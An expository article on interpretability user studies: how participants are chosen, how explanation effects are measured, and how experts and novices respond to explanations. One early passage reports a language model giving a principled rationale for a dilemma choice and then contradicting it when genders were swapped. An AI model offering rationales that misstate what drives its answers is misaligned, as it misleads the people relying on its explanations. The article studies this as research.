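# Choosing, Screening, Training and Paying Participants in Interpretability User Studies

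## What an interpretability user study measures

An interpretability user study is an experiment in which people use explanations of an AI model while researchers measure their performance or judgement. Most modern models are too complex for anyone to follow from input to output. For example, a neural network might score loan applications using a long chain of arithmetic that means nothing to a loan officer. An explanation is a simplified account of what drove the output, and whether it helps depends on the loan officer as well as the account.

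Researchers seldom test explainable AI with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a publication database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They could confirm that 128 of these (0.7%) had tested anything with people. Their search relied on phrases such as "user evaluation" in titles and abstracts, so it will have missed some studies, but even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be 7%.

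### Four kinds of explanation

A feature highlight marks the parts of an input that pushed the output one way or the other. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed students a neural network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One review read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the network labelled it positive. LIME, a method that fits a simple weighted sum to a model's behaviour around a single input, gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights that together outweighed the −0.23 it gave "sucks".

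Another approach is to show a similar training example. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes the usual method, which is to measure the new case's distance from each training case and show the nearest ones with the same label. For the film review above, Hase and Bansal used a network that classifies inputs by their similarity to stored cases. The closest match was a review calling a film "a perfectly acceptable widget" though not a great movie. The reader has to notice that both reviews begin with criticism and become more favorable after the "but".

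A neuron visualisation shows what one unit inside a network responds to. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) gave people pictures that strongly activate a chosen part of an image classifier. Some were ordinary photographs, and others were synthetic images optimised to activate that part as much as possible. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants looked at five strongly activating photographs for each of two units and named what each set had in common. One unit responded to leafless branches and the other to bodies of water. Participants took an average of 25 minutes to do both.

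Language models can also write a rationale, a text that gives reasons for an answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which staying on course kills four men and swerving kills four women. The model chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, though anyone who relied on the rationale would have predicted that it would stay on course again.

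### What participants do

Researchers call the task of predicting a model's output simulation, and simulatability is how well a person can do it. In forward simulation, the participant sees an input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input with its output and predicts the output for an altered input. Students in Hase and Bansal's experiment predicted the network's output for "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". Three of six answers were right before the students saw a LIME or similar-example explanation, and five of six were right afterwards.

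The meaning of "counterfactual" has shifted slightly. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed asking participants what must change in an input for the model to give a chosen output. Hase and Bansal instead had student participants predict the result of a given change, which is easier to run at scale, and recent work such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) follows that usage. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) used both forms. Participants said which single feature an applicant could change to get a score of 50 from the model, and whether raising a given feature would raise or lower the score.

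Studies of individual neurons use the same idea. Borowski and colleagues showed participants two new photographs and asked which one strongly activates the unit. Participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the explanation was a set of photographs and 82% when it was a set of synthetic images. With no explanation, they were right about half the time, which is chance. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) used a counterfactual version of the task. It showed 323 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, two copies of an image, each with a different patch covered, and asked which copy would still activate the unit more.

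In simulation tasks, knowledgeable participants may answer the question themselves instead of predicting the model's answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, described the language model as a "robot" and told participants to predict its answer to a yes/no question and set aside their own beliefs. Hase and Bansal included as many wrong model outputs as right ones, so that someone who always gave the true label would score no better than chance.

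Other tasks come closer to the purposes for which people might want an explanation:

- Deciding with AI help. The participant sees the model's output and makes the final decision, and the researcher scores the decision. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, had professional fraud analysts approve, reject or escalate online purchases, and weighted each mistake by the money it would cost the merchant.
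- Finding a model's fault. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a survey of 97 user studies, list several scores for this, among them the number of bugs a person finds and the share of participants who notice a bias.
- Rating. Participants say how clear, useful or convincing an explanation is. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), they compared word highlights with written explanations of a fake-review detector, side by side, over six reviews. A comparison like that can rank two explanations and still leave open whether either one helps.

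Ratings are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation highly then predicted the model's outputs better. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, which is consistent with a modest link or none. In the studies that Rong and colleagues surveyed, explanations tended to make people feel they understood more, but results were mixed when their understanding was tested.

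### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by how closely each resembles real use. Their scheme is still standard, and each level depends on an assumption about people.

| Level | Who takes part | Task | Assumption about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A computed score, such as how few features an explanation uses | Earlier experiments have shown that people do better with explanations that score well |
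| Human-grounded | Usually lay participants | A simplified version of the real task | The simplified task keeps what matters, and these participants use explanations much as the intended users would |
| Application-grounded | The intended users | The real task, or part of it | The users in the study resemble those who will work with the system later |

User studies occupy the lower two rows. The case for human-grounded work is partly cost, since lay participants are easier to find than doctors. It also suits general questions, such as which format people understand best under time pressure. But Amarasinghe and colleagues object that predicting a model's output is rarely part of anyone's job, and they cite an experiment in which success at simulation did not carry over to real decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves worried about replacing experts with lay participants, because a clinician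 already groups many separate facts under a single diagnosis and so may want a larger and more detailed explanation than a newcomer could absorb. They advised matching the evaluation to the claim, so that a method for a particular application is tested in that application or something close to it.

The word "expert" covers two unrelated kinds of training. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) distinguishes knowledge of machine learning, knowledge of the data domain, and familiarity with the setting in which people use the system. A domain expert has training in the task that the model performs, as a radiologist does for a model that reads X-rays. An AI expert has training in machine learning but may have none in reading X-rays. Lay participants have neither kind of training. The "experts" in Borowski and colleagues' experiment were people familiar with image-processing networks, whereas the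 fraud analysts of Amarasinghe and colleagues were domain experts, so grouping them under one label would mix people with little in common.

Some samples fall in between. The 32 undergraduates in Hase and Bansal's study had each taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, which gave them more training than most people but much less than a professional. The recruitment channel is separate from expertise. A crowdworker, someone who takes paid tasks through an online platform, is usually a lay participant but could be a nurse.

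### The explanation effect and how to estimate it

The quantity of interest in most of these experiments is the explanation effect:

*explanation effect = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it*

Hase and Bansal estimated it for LIME at 11.3 percentage points, give or take 8.8, when the model predicted people's income from census-style records. For film reviews the estimate was 1.0 point, give or take 9.6. (Where the outcome is something other than accuracy, such as money lost to fraud, the same subtraction applies.)

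The difference in performance between two conditions measures the effect of an explanation only if the conditions are otherwise identical. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier trial in which anaesthetists worked either unaided or with both an AI risk score and an explanation. The doctors did better with both, but the score alone might explain the whole improvement. In their own study, fraud analysts therefore reviewed some cases with only the transaction data, others with the model's score added, and others with both the score and an explanation. They also included random and irrelevant explanations to test whether the content mattered or only the presence of something that looked like an explanation.

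A person who already predicts well has little room to improve. Mayne and colleagues correct for this by dividing an explanation's effect on accuracy by the largest possible gain, which is 1 minus the accuracy without the explanation. Suppose an explanation raises lay participants' accuracy from 60% to 68% and experts' accuracy from 90% to 92%. The raw effects are 8 and 2 percentage points, but each is a fifth of the group's largest possible gain. Their predictors were language models, but the formula works equally well for people, and it matters most when a study compares groups whose accuracy differs before they see the explanation.

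Researchers can obtain the two accuracies in two basic ways. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one condition, assigned at random. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), for example, 191 people from the recruitment platform Prolific saw one of three kinds of neuron visualisation or, in the control group, none. In a within-subjects design, every participant goes through all the conditions. Rong and colleagues classify slightly over 55% of their 97 studies as between-subjects, about 30% as within-subjects, and the rest as mixtures of the two.

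Within-subjects designs need fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison, so differences in skill largely cancel out. This helps when participants are scarce; Rong and colleagues mention studies with fourteen medical professionals and with five radiologists. But order can matter, because people improve with practice or get tired, and what they learn from an explanation carries over to later tasks. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, students studied 16 examples, made predictions, studied the same 16 examples with explanations, and predicted again. The researchers attribute any gain to the explanations, although the students had also seen the examples a second time.

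Researchers can randomly assign who sees an explanation, but neither design lets them randomly assign expertise. If an explanation helps radiologists more than students, the reason may be the radiologists' training, or it may be age, motivation or any other difference between the groups.

### Why the mix of participants matters

Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the people in the sample, but other people may respond differently. If they do, the average effect depends on who takes part. In a sample with several groups, it is the average of the groups' effects, weighted by each group's share of the sample.

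Suppose an explanation lowers novices' accuracy by 4 points, perhaps because it makes wrong outputs look convincing, and raises experts' accuracy by 8 points, because they can tell when the highlighted features are irrelevant. If 80% of participants are novices, the average effect is 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 8 = −1.6 points. If 80% are experts, it is 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 8 = +5.6 points.

| Novices in the sample | Experts in the sample | Average explanation effect |
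|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −4.0 points |
| 80% | 20% | −1.6 points |
| two thirds | one third | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | +2.0 points |
| 20% | 80% | +5.6 points |
| 0% | 100% | +8.0 points |

The explanation is the same in every row. A team that happened to recruit two novices for every expert would report that the explanation has no effect, even though it affects both groups.

Druckman and Kam (2009), in *Students as Experimental Participants*, simulated a political message that moves people with unsettled opinions by 5 points and people with firm opinions not at all. A sample with 90% unsettled people gave an average effect of 4.5 points, and one with 10% gave 0.5. When they made the effect the same for everybody, every sample recovered it, whatever its mix of people. With 200 simulated participants, they could estimate the two groups' effects separately without bias even when one group was only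 10% of the sample, provided the analysis allowed for the difference. However, a small group can leave a wide margin of error. A study that records who its participants are and reports each group's effect lets readers work out the average for the population they care about.

Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) repeated 27 survey experiments, first run on nationally representative samples, with online convenience samples. The results were very similar, which they attribute to effects that vary little from person to person. This gives some support for recruiting online, but such survey experiments seldom require specialist skill, while using an explanation of a medical or financial model often does.

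Researchers make four choices that can change the average. Recruitment determines each group's share of the sample, since a crowdwork platform and a hospital supply different people. Exclusion changes those shares and can also remove careless answers that would add noise to the estimate. Training can change the effect within a group, so a novice who has practised reading LIME weights may no longer lose 4 points. Payment can change both the shares and the effects, because money influences who signs up and how closely they study the explanation.

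## Reviews of who takes part and whether it matters on average

Most published tests of explanations have used lay participants. The most detailed count is in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps (feature highlights for images, usually drawn as heatmaps).

| Who took part | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lay participants, mostly from MTurk | 42 | 61.8% |
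| Not stated | 11 | 16.2% |
| People with a technical background, such as computer science students | 5 | 7.4% |
| Domain experts | 6 | 8.8% |
| AI experts | 4 | 5.9% |

Müller presumes that the eleven studies without any description also used lay people, which would bring their share to 78%.

The proportions look much the same in explainable AI as a whole. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 user studies from 2012 to July 2022. It classed 152 (69%) as studies of lay users only, and about a tenth included domain experts.

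However, researchers often only assume that their participants are lay users. Peters and Carman counted crowdworkers as lay users if the researchers said nothing more about them, and in 107 of the 152 lay-user studies they found no sign that anyone had asked participants about experience with programming or machine learning. A software developer who does tasks on MTurk would count as a lay participant in those studies. Earlier experiments found that people with a technical background respond differently to explanations, so some results for "lay users" probably mix two groups in unknown proportions.

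Researchers also tend to choose tasks that suit the people they can recruit. Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 used everyday pictures that anyone can classify and 12 used categories that are easy to confuse, such as similar bird species. Only eight used material that normally requires an expert: six used medical images, one sonar images and one chess positions. Three of the 68 looked at whether the results depended on participants' domain or AI expertise.

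The more recent *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examined 37 studies of AI systems that help people analyse data and make decisions. Ziadeh and Knoche list insufficient testing with target users and poor descriptions of tasks among the field's main problems. They want researchers to report participants' expertise in the domain, in AI and in data analysis. Expertise in data analysis is easy to overlook, and a doctor who knows a great deal about diabetes may know very little about regression. Without such details, it is hard to make sense of conflicting results. Ziadeh and Knoche mention, for example, that studies disagree on whether domain experts trust AI recommendations too readily.

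### Sample sizes and sweeping conclusions

Peters and Carman found no stated reason for the number of participants in 194 of the 220 studies they reviewed (88%). Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis, a calculation done before recruiting to determine how many people a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.

Detecting a difference in explanation effects between groups takes more participants than detecting an average effect of the same size. Suppose a study has just enough participants to detect an average explanation effect of 10 percentage points, and half are experts and half are novices. The estimate for each group has twice the variance of the estimate for the full sample. Subtracting one group's estimate from the other's adds their variances, so the estimated difference has four times the variance of the original estimate. The study would therefore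 need four times as many people to detect a 10-point difference between the groups equally reliably, and even more if experts were a small minority. A small study that finds no difference between experts and novices is weak evidence that none exists.

Peters and Carman also report that 150 of the 220 papers (68%) drew conclusions about "users" or "people" in general. They applied a strict standard, counting any paper with even one broad sentence in the present tense. In one case, the only correction they suggested was changing "prefer" to "preferred", so the figure partly reflects how authors word their findings. A more telling result is that 127 of those 150 papers did not justify their sample size.

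In the quantitative papers, Peters and Carman found a weak correlation (0.17) between sample size and breadth of claims, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061). When they left out papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, the correlation became significant (p = 0.027) but rose only to 0.21. Both analyses suggest a slight tendency for researchers with larger samples to make broader claims, as one might hope.

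A larger sample does not help if everyone in it is alike. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, used the same literature search to examine where participants in 206 studies came from. Almost half the papers (99) did not report this. Of the other 107, 87 had participants only from countries that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), 11 had mixed samples and 9 had only non-WEIRD samples. Papers with narrow samples were no less likely to draw broad conclusions, and 63 of the 87 WEIRD-only papers generalised beyond the population they had studied.

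It is less clear whether this biases the results. Peters and Carman cite psychological experiments in which Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's character or beliefs, while participants in countries such as India, Korea and China put more weight on social roles and circumstances. They infer that explanations of a model's internal workings, which 89% of the studies tested, may suit Western users better. But explaining why a man robbed a bank is very different from reading a heatmap, and they acknowledge that they know of no experiment that has tested this inference.

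### The pooled results

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, took on the question of whether participant type changes results. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI's help. From these figures they calculated two quantities:

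*synergy = performance together − performance of whichever is better alone*

*augmentation = performance together − performance of people alone*

They expressed both as Hedges' g, which divides the difference by the standard deviation so that results on different scales can be averaged. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The first figure may be somewhat inflated, because tests for publication bias suggested that comparisons with people alone are more likely to be published when they favour people with AI. The tests did not suggest such bias in the second comparison.

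The results behind these averages vary widely. I-squared, the percentage of the variation in results that does not come from sampling error, was 97.7% for synergy and 93.8% for augmentation. In the supplement to their preprint, Vaccaro and colleagues estimate the variance of the true synergy effects at 1.19, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average effect. Of the 315 results from decision tasks scored by accuracy, 44% showed positive synergy even though the average was negative.

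To explain the variation, they looked for moderators, which are features of an experiment that go with larger or smaller effects. Four of the comparisons bear on participants and explanations:

| Comparison | Group | Synergy (g) | Augmentation (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shown | No | −0.21 | 0.65 |
| | Yes | −0.25 | 0.62 |
| Expert participants | No | −0.23 | 0.63 |
| | Yes | −0.23 | 0.67 |
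| Crowdworkers | No | −0.14 | 0.66 |
| | Yes | −0.29 | 0.62 |
| Better alone | AI | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| | People | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Only the last of these comparisons shows a statistically significant difference, and it is large. Synergy was one standard deviation higher when people alone were better than the AI alone. Results were also better for creating content than for making decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers "may wish to de-emphasize this line of inquiry", meaning work on explanations, confidence scores and participant type. They would rather see work on whether people or the AI are better alone, what the task is, and how people and AI divide it.

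Other reviews of explanations have similar results. Of the 47 studies in Müller's review that compared saliency maps with no explanation, 55% reported a benefit, 30% a harmful effect and 70% no effect (many reported different effects for different conditions or measures). Müller also cites a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), in which people given an AI's output with explanations did better than people working unaided, but no better than people given only the output.

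The pooled experiments leave out a large part of interpretability research. Vaccaro and colleagues required a score for the AI alone, but that score is not useful in simulation studies, where participants predict a model's output, because a model always agrees with itself. In more than half of the studies Müller reviewed, participants predicted or judged the AI. Saliency maps helped more often in those studies than when people classified images themselves, and most consistently when the aim was to find a bug or bias. Advice based on decision tasks may not carry over to studies where people predict or judge the AI.

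### Opposite effects can cancel out

Whether an explanation helps experts more than novices is a question about two factors at once. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each factor in a separate regression. They compared experts with non-experts regardless of whether anyone saw an explanation, and results with and without explanations regardless of who took part. Both comparisons can come out at zero even when the explanation effect is quite different in the two groups, as these invented synergy scores show:

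| | Without explanation | With explanation | Explanation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | −0.13 | −0.33 | −0.20 |
| Experts | −0.33 | −0.13 | +0.20 |
| Average | −0.23 | −0.23 | 0 |

The average here is −0.23 for experts, for non-experts, and for conditions with and without explanations. In the preprint, Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that some of their factors interact, but say they had too few studies to detect it.

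Even the simple comparison between experts and non-experts is imprecise. The estimate is −0.23 for both groups, with a confidence interval of −0.42 to −0.04 for one and −0.51 to 0.04 for the other. If the two estimates are roughly independent, the data are compatible with a true difference of about 0.3 in either direction, which is larger than the average effect.

Some evidence now suggests that the average effect of explanations hides opposite effects. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, recording whether participants were told the correct answer after each case. Synergy was clearly negative when people saw explanations without this feedback (g = −0.31, with a 95% credible interval from −0.48 to −0.11), and tended to be positive when they had both (g = 0.30, from −0.18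 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

The positive estimate rests on only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. No study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could be responsible, although the direction stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for each of the original moderators in turn. Feedback is part of a study's design rather than a trait of its participants, but the average effect of explanations could differ by expertise in the same way.

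### Experts usually get expert tasks

The other difficulty is that researchers match participants to tasks instead of assigning them at random. They show X-rays to radiologists and hotel reviews to crowdworkers. Comparing expert studies with non-expert studies therefore also means comparing hard tasks with easy ones, and one AI model with another.

This could easily hide a real benefit of expertise. Take the pooled estimates of 0.46 when people are better alone and −0.54 when the AI is. For any group of experiments, the average synergy is then

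*0.46 × (1 − s) − 0.54 × s = 0.46 − s*

where *s* is the share of results in which the AI is better alone. Suppose that *s* is 69% for non-experts, which gives them an average of −0.23. Suppose also that expertise adds 0.2 to synergy, but that experts more often face an AI that outperforms them, so that their share is 89%. Their average is 0.46 − 0.89 + 0.2, which is again −0.23. These shares are invented, but expert tasks may well lean that way. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the paper, one referee gives radiology and bail decisions as examples of work in which algorithms can outperform people on average.

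One way to control for relative skill is to compare experts and non-experts only where the same side, human or AI, is better alone. This can remove part of the effect of expertise, because expertise makes people better at the task and so more likely to outperform the AI. The comparison then shows only what expertise adds beyond skill, such as knowing when an explanation makes no medical sense.

Whether someone is "better than the AI" also depends as much on the task as on the person. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) in which participants from the same pool worked on several tasks with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On bird pictures, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Every participant would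 count as a non-expert, yet people alone were less accurate than the AI on the reviews and more accurate on the birds, and whether people outperform the AI is the most important divide in the meta-analysis.

Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to how well people do the task alone. This depends heavily on who takes part, so the recommendation fits poorly with the advice to de-emphasise participant type. Their results give good reason to doubt that the label "expert" predicts much by itself, but they do not show that a team testing an explanation for radiologists can recruit crowdworkers and expect the same answer.

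### What would count for and against the advice

Better evidence would come from experiments that use the same cases, AI model and explanations for experts and non-experts, and randomly assign whether participants see the explanations. The advice would gain support if explanations had nearly the same effect in both groups, with narrow margins of error, both on tasks where people beat the AI and on tasks where they do not. A larger meta-analysis would also support it if it included expertise, explanations and their interaction in one statistical model and found the interaction close to zero.

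Such experiments would have to be large. In a between-subjects design with equal groups, detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the effects of explanations on experts and non-experts, with the usual 80% power, requires about 1,400 people. Half of them must be experts, and few researchers can recruit 700 specialists such as radiologists. Within-subjects designs need fewer participants, and several teams could pool their data if they used the same materials.

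Repeated findings that an explanation helps one group and harms the other would count heavily against the advice. So would a large gap between the groups that remained after researchers adjusted for each group's accuracy without the explanation. If the adjustment removed the gap, the advice would be half right, because researchers could stop treating "expert" as a separate category but would still need participants whose skill at the task matched that of the intended users.

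## Experts and non-experts shown the same explanations

Several experiments have given experts and non-experts the same explanations of the same model. This avoids the problem of comparing radiologists on X-rays with crowdworkers on hotel reviews, but the results are easy to misread, because "it works better for experts" can mean several things. Suppose that participants predict a model's output with no explanation, with highlights, or with similar examples, and that they score as follows (the numbers are invented):

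| | No explanation | Highlights | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50% | 56% | 60% |
| Experts | 70% | 78% | 74% |

Experts score higher in every column. This difference in *level* alone would not matter much to a team that tests explanations on crowdworkers, since an explanation can raise a low score as much as a high one.

A difference in *gain* means that the effect of the explanations differs between groups. Showing similar examples adds 10 points for novices but only 4 for experts, so a team that tested these examples on novices would overestimate how much they help experts.

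A difference in *ranking* means the groups do best with different formats. Novices do best with similar examples and experts with highlights, so the same team would also choose the wrong format for experts.

If experts and non-experts rank explanation formats differently, they must gain different amounts from at least one format. But one group can gain twice as much as the other from every format and still rank them the same way. A study needs a condition without explanations to measure gain, and at least two formats to measure ranking. Many studies meet only one of these requirements.

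### A quiz with a computer teammate

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *What can AI do for me?*, recruited 40 quiz enthusiasts through an online forum and 40 novices through MTurk to play Quizbowl, a trivia game popular with students. Each question appears word by word, with the hardest clues first, and a player can interrupt at any point to answer. A right answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses five, so a good player answers early but does not guess wildly.

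Each player had a computer teammate, a text-search program that found the past quiz question or Wikipedia page most similar to the clues so far and proposed its answer. It was simple even for 2019. Feng and Boyd-Graber chose it because they could read the reasons for its answers directly from the model, whereas explanations of neural networks are approximations. The program could offer three kinds of help:

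- a list of its ten best guesses, with scores
- highlights on the words in the question that had led to its top guess
- evidence, meaning extracts from the texts it had found

The researchers randomly switched each kind of help on or off for each question, so every player saw a mixture of the eight possible combinations, including no help.

The analysis covered 30 experts and 30 novices, excluding players who had answered very few questions. Experts were more accurate than novices, and the help changed their accuracy less. The most useful single aid was highlights for experts and evidence for novices. Combining the two helped experts further but gave novices no extra benefit, perhaps because they had too much to read in too little time.

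Novices also trusted the computer too readily. Without help they waited much longer than experts before answering, but with help they answered at about the same point, although they were still less accurate. Experts were better at ignoring bad suggestions, but they also sometimes ignored good ones. On one question the computer correctly proposed Copernicus and showed a relevant extract, but three experts rejected it and gave other answers.

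It is hard to know how much of this is due to skill. Experts played against each other, and those who finished all 160 questions could win prizes. Novices played alone and had to answer at least 20 questions and end with a positive score. Someone racing an opponent has less time to look away from the question and read an extract, so competition alone might make highlights more attractive. Experts also got more practice with the display, answering 66 questions each on average, compared with 20 for novices.

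Another difficulty is that the condition without help also hid the computer's answer, which the evidence could reveal. For a question about the essay *Civil Disobedience*, for example, the extract named its author, Thoreau. Seeing the name helps a novice who has never heard of the essay a lot, so evidence would look like a good explanation even if the novice learned nothing about why the computer chose that answer.

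Feng and Boyd-Graber analysed the two groups separately and did not test whether the difference between them was larger than chance would produce. Novices gave 600 answers, about 75 for each combination of aids. With 75 answers, a percentage near 50 has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the order of the aids could easily change in a repeat of the experiment. The study gives good reason to suspect that experts and novices need different explanations, but does not establish it.

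### Knowing the subject

Experts differ from novices in many ways besides what they know, so Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, varied the material and kept the people the same. They asked 96 English speakers on Prolific to check a neural network's classifications of handwritten digits. Half the digits were ordinary Arabic numerals and half were in Kannada, a script used in southern India. The explanation for each classification was three similar images from the network's training data.

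Participants recognised nearly all of the network's correct readings of Arabic numerals and 90% of its correct readings of Kannada. They spotted 77% of its errors on Arabic numerals but only 43% on Kannada, a much wider gap. They spent about 15 seconds on each error in both scripts, so they did not make up for their unfamiliarity with Kannada by looking longer. Their trust in the system did not differ significantly between the scripts either.

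This is a large difference in performance, but every item had an explanation, so the experiment could not measure how much the explanations helped. Ford and Keane conclude that the similar images did not help people find errors in the unfamiliar script, but they did not test how many errors the same people would have found without the images. Kannada digits may also be harder to tell apart, even for people who read them every day. The researchers matched the two sets for visual similarity, which makes this less likely, but they did not test any Kannada readers.

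Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, also found that novices missed errors, this time by comparing two separate groups of people. Of their 111 participants, 55 had at least a year of university coursework in entomology and the rest had little or no knowledge of it. Everyone reviewed the same 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods. An entomologist had prepared a species name for each photograph and a heatmap of the parts of the image that supposedly led to that name. The entomologist had deliberately made 21 of the 40 names wrong.

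Half the participants saw all the correct names first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. The order made little difference to novices, who trusted the system throughout and overestimated its accuracy. Experts who saw the correct names first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared. Experts who saw the errors first distrusted the system from the start, and most never came to trust it. One complained that "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous".

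The order therefore affects how different the two groups look. Averaged over the session, only the experts who saw the errors first reported significantly lower trust than novices. If the researchers had put the errors last for everyone, they might have reported that expertise makes little difference to average trust (though novices did report more trust in both orders on a questionnaire at the end). Unlike Feng and Boyd-Graber, they tested the interaction between expertise and order directly, and it was highly significant. But they had no condition without heatmaps, so the same interaction might have appeared without them.

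#### Doctors and annotated X-rays

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) is the best attempt to measure gain. It compared 106 radiologists with 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have much less training in reading them. Every doctor received written findings and a suggested diagnosis for each patient. On half the X-rays, chosen at random, arrows also pointed to the area the diagnosis was based on. The researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from a radiologist, although a radiologist had prepared all of it.

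Radiologists were more accurate overall. The arrows raised the accuracy of the other doctors by 5.66 percentage points (p = 0.042) and that of radiologists by 3.41 points (p = 0.120). The first result is statistically significant and the second is not, and the paper's title reflects this. But the relevant question is whether 5.66 differs significantly from 3.41, and the main analysis did not test that. The published p-values allow a rough calculation. They imply standard errors of about 2.8 and 2.2 points, so the standard error of the difference is

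*√(2.8² + 2.2²) ≈ 3.6 points*

The non-radiologists gained 2.25 points more than the radiologists, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to +9. The arrows could therefore have helped the non-radiologists much more than the radiologists, or somewhat less.

Radiologists also had less room to improve. With arrows and advice labelled as AI, they were right 94.6% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the other doctors. On the hardest case, where everyone did worse, the arrows seemed to help radiologists considerably. This suggests that explanations help them on cases they find difficult, and that the study had too few such cases to show it. Gaube and colleagues analysed only six cases and had fewer than the 128 doctors per group they had planned.

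A more serious limitation is that the advice was always correct. The researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate if the doctor agreed with the advice, so anything that made doctors more likely to follow advice would also have raised their measured accuracy. In an earlier study with the same X-rays, doctors often failed to reject wrong advice. If arrows make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right, the doctors whose accuracy improved most in this experiment could also be the ones whose accuracy falls most when the AI is wrong.

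#### What makes an explanation convincing

Someone who knows the subject can check whether an explanation makes sense. Someone who does not has to look for other signs of quality. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested this on 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, using three tasks that swapped the roles of expert and novice:

- Telling male from female monarch butterflies. The researchers taught the students how to do this (males have black spots on their hindwings and thinner veins) but did not teach the doctors.
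- Telling monarchs from viceroys, a similar species. They taught both groups.
- Telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung on an X-ray. They taught neither group, but the doctors already knew.

If doctors and students differ because of what they know, the difference should reverse between identifying the sex of butterflies and reading X-rays, and disappear when both groups know the answer, whereas if they differ simply because they are different kinds of people, it should have the same direction in every task.

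For each image, participants saw which areas had supposedly influenced a model. These were either the relevant areas, such as the spots on the wing, or irrelevant ones. They also saw a faithfulness score, which was either very high or very low and supposedly showed how accurately the highlights reflected the model's behaviour. They then said whether they would recommend the model, on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). Averaging the published results gives these effects on the recommendation:

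| Task | Group | Relevant rather than irrelevant highlights | High rather than low faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly sexes | Students (taught) | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| | Doctors (not taught) | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| X-rays | Doctors | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| | Students | +0.1 | +0.2 |

People who knew the subject, whether students judging butterflies or doctors judging lungs, strongly preferred models whose highlights fell in the right place. When the students and doctors had both learned to tell monarchs from viceroys, their ratings did not differ significantly. The result is persuasive even with only 44 people, because the ratings varied with knowledge rather than profession.

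Han and colleagues also conclude that lay people base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is weaker. The doctors judging butterflies showed this pattern, but the students judging X-rays paid little attention to either cue and responded to the faithfulness score less than the doctors in that task did. A safer conclusion is that people without domain knowledge had little to base their trust on and that some of them used the score.

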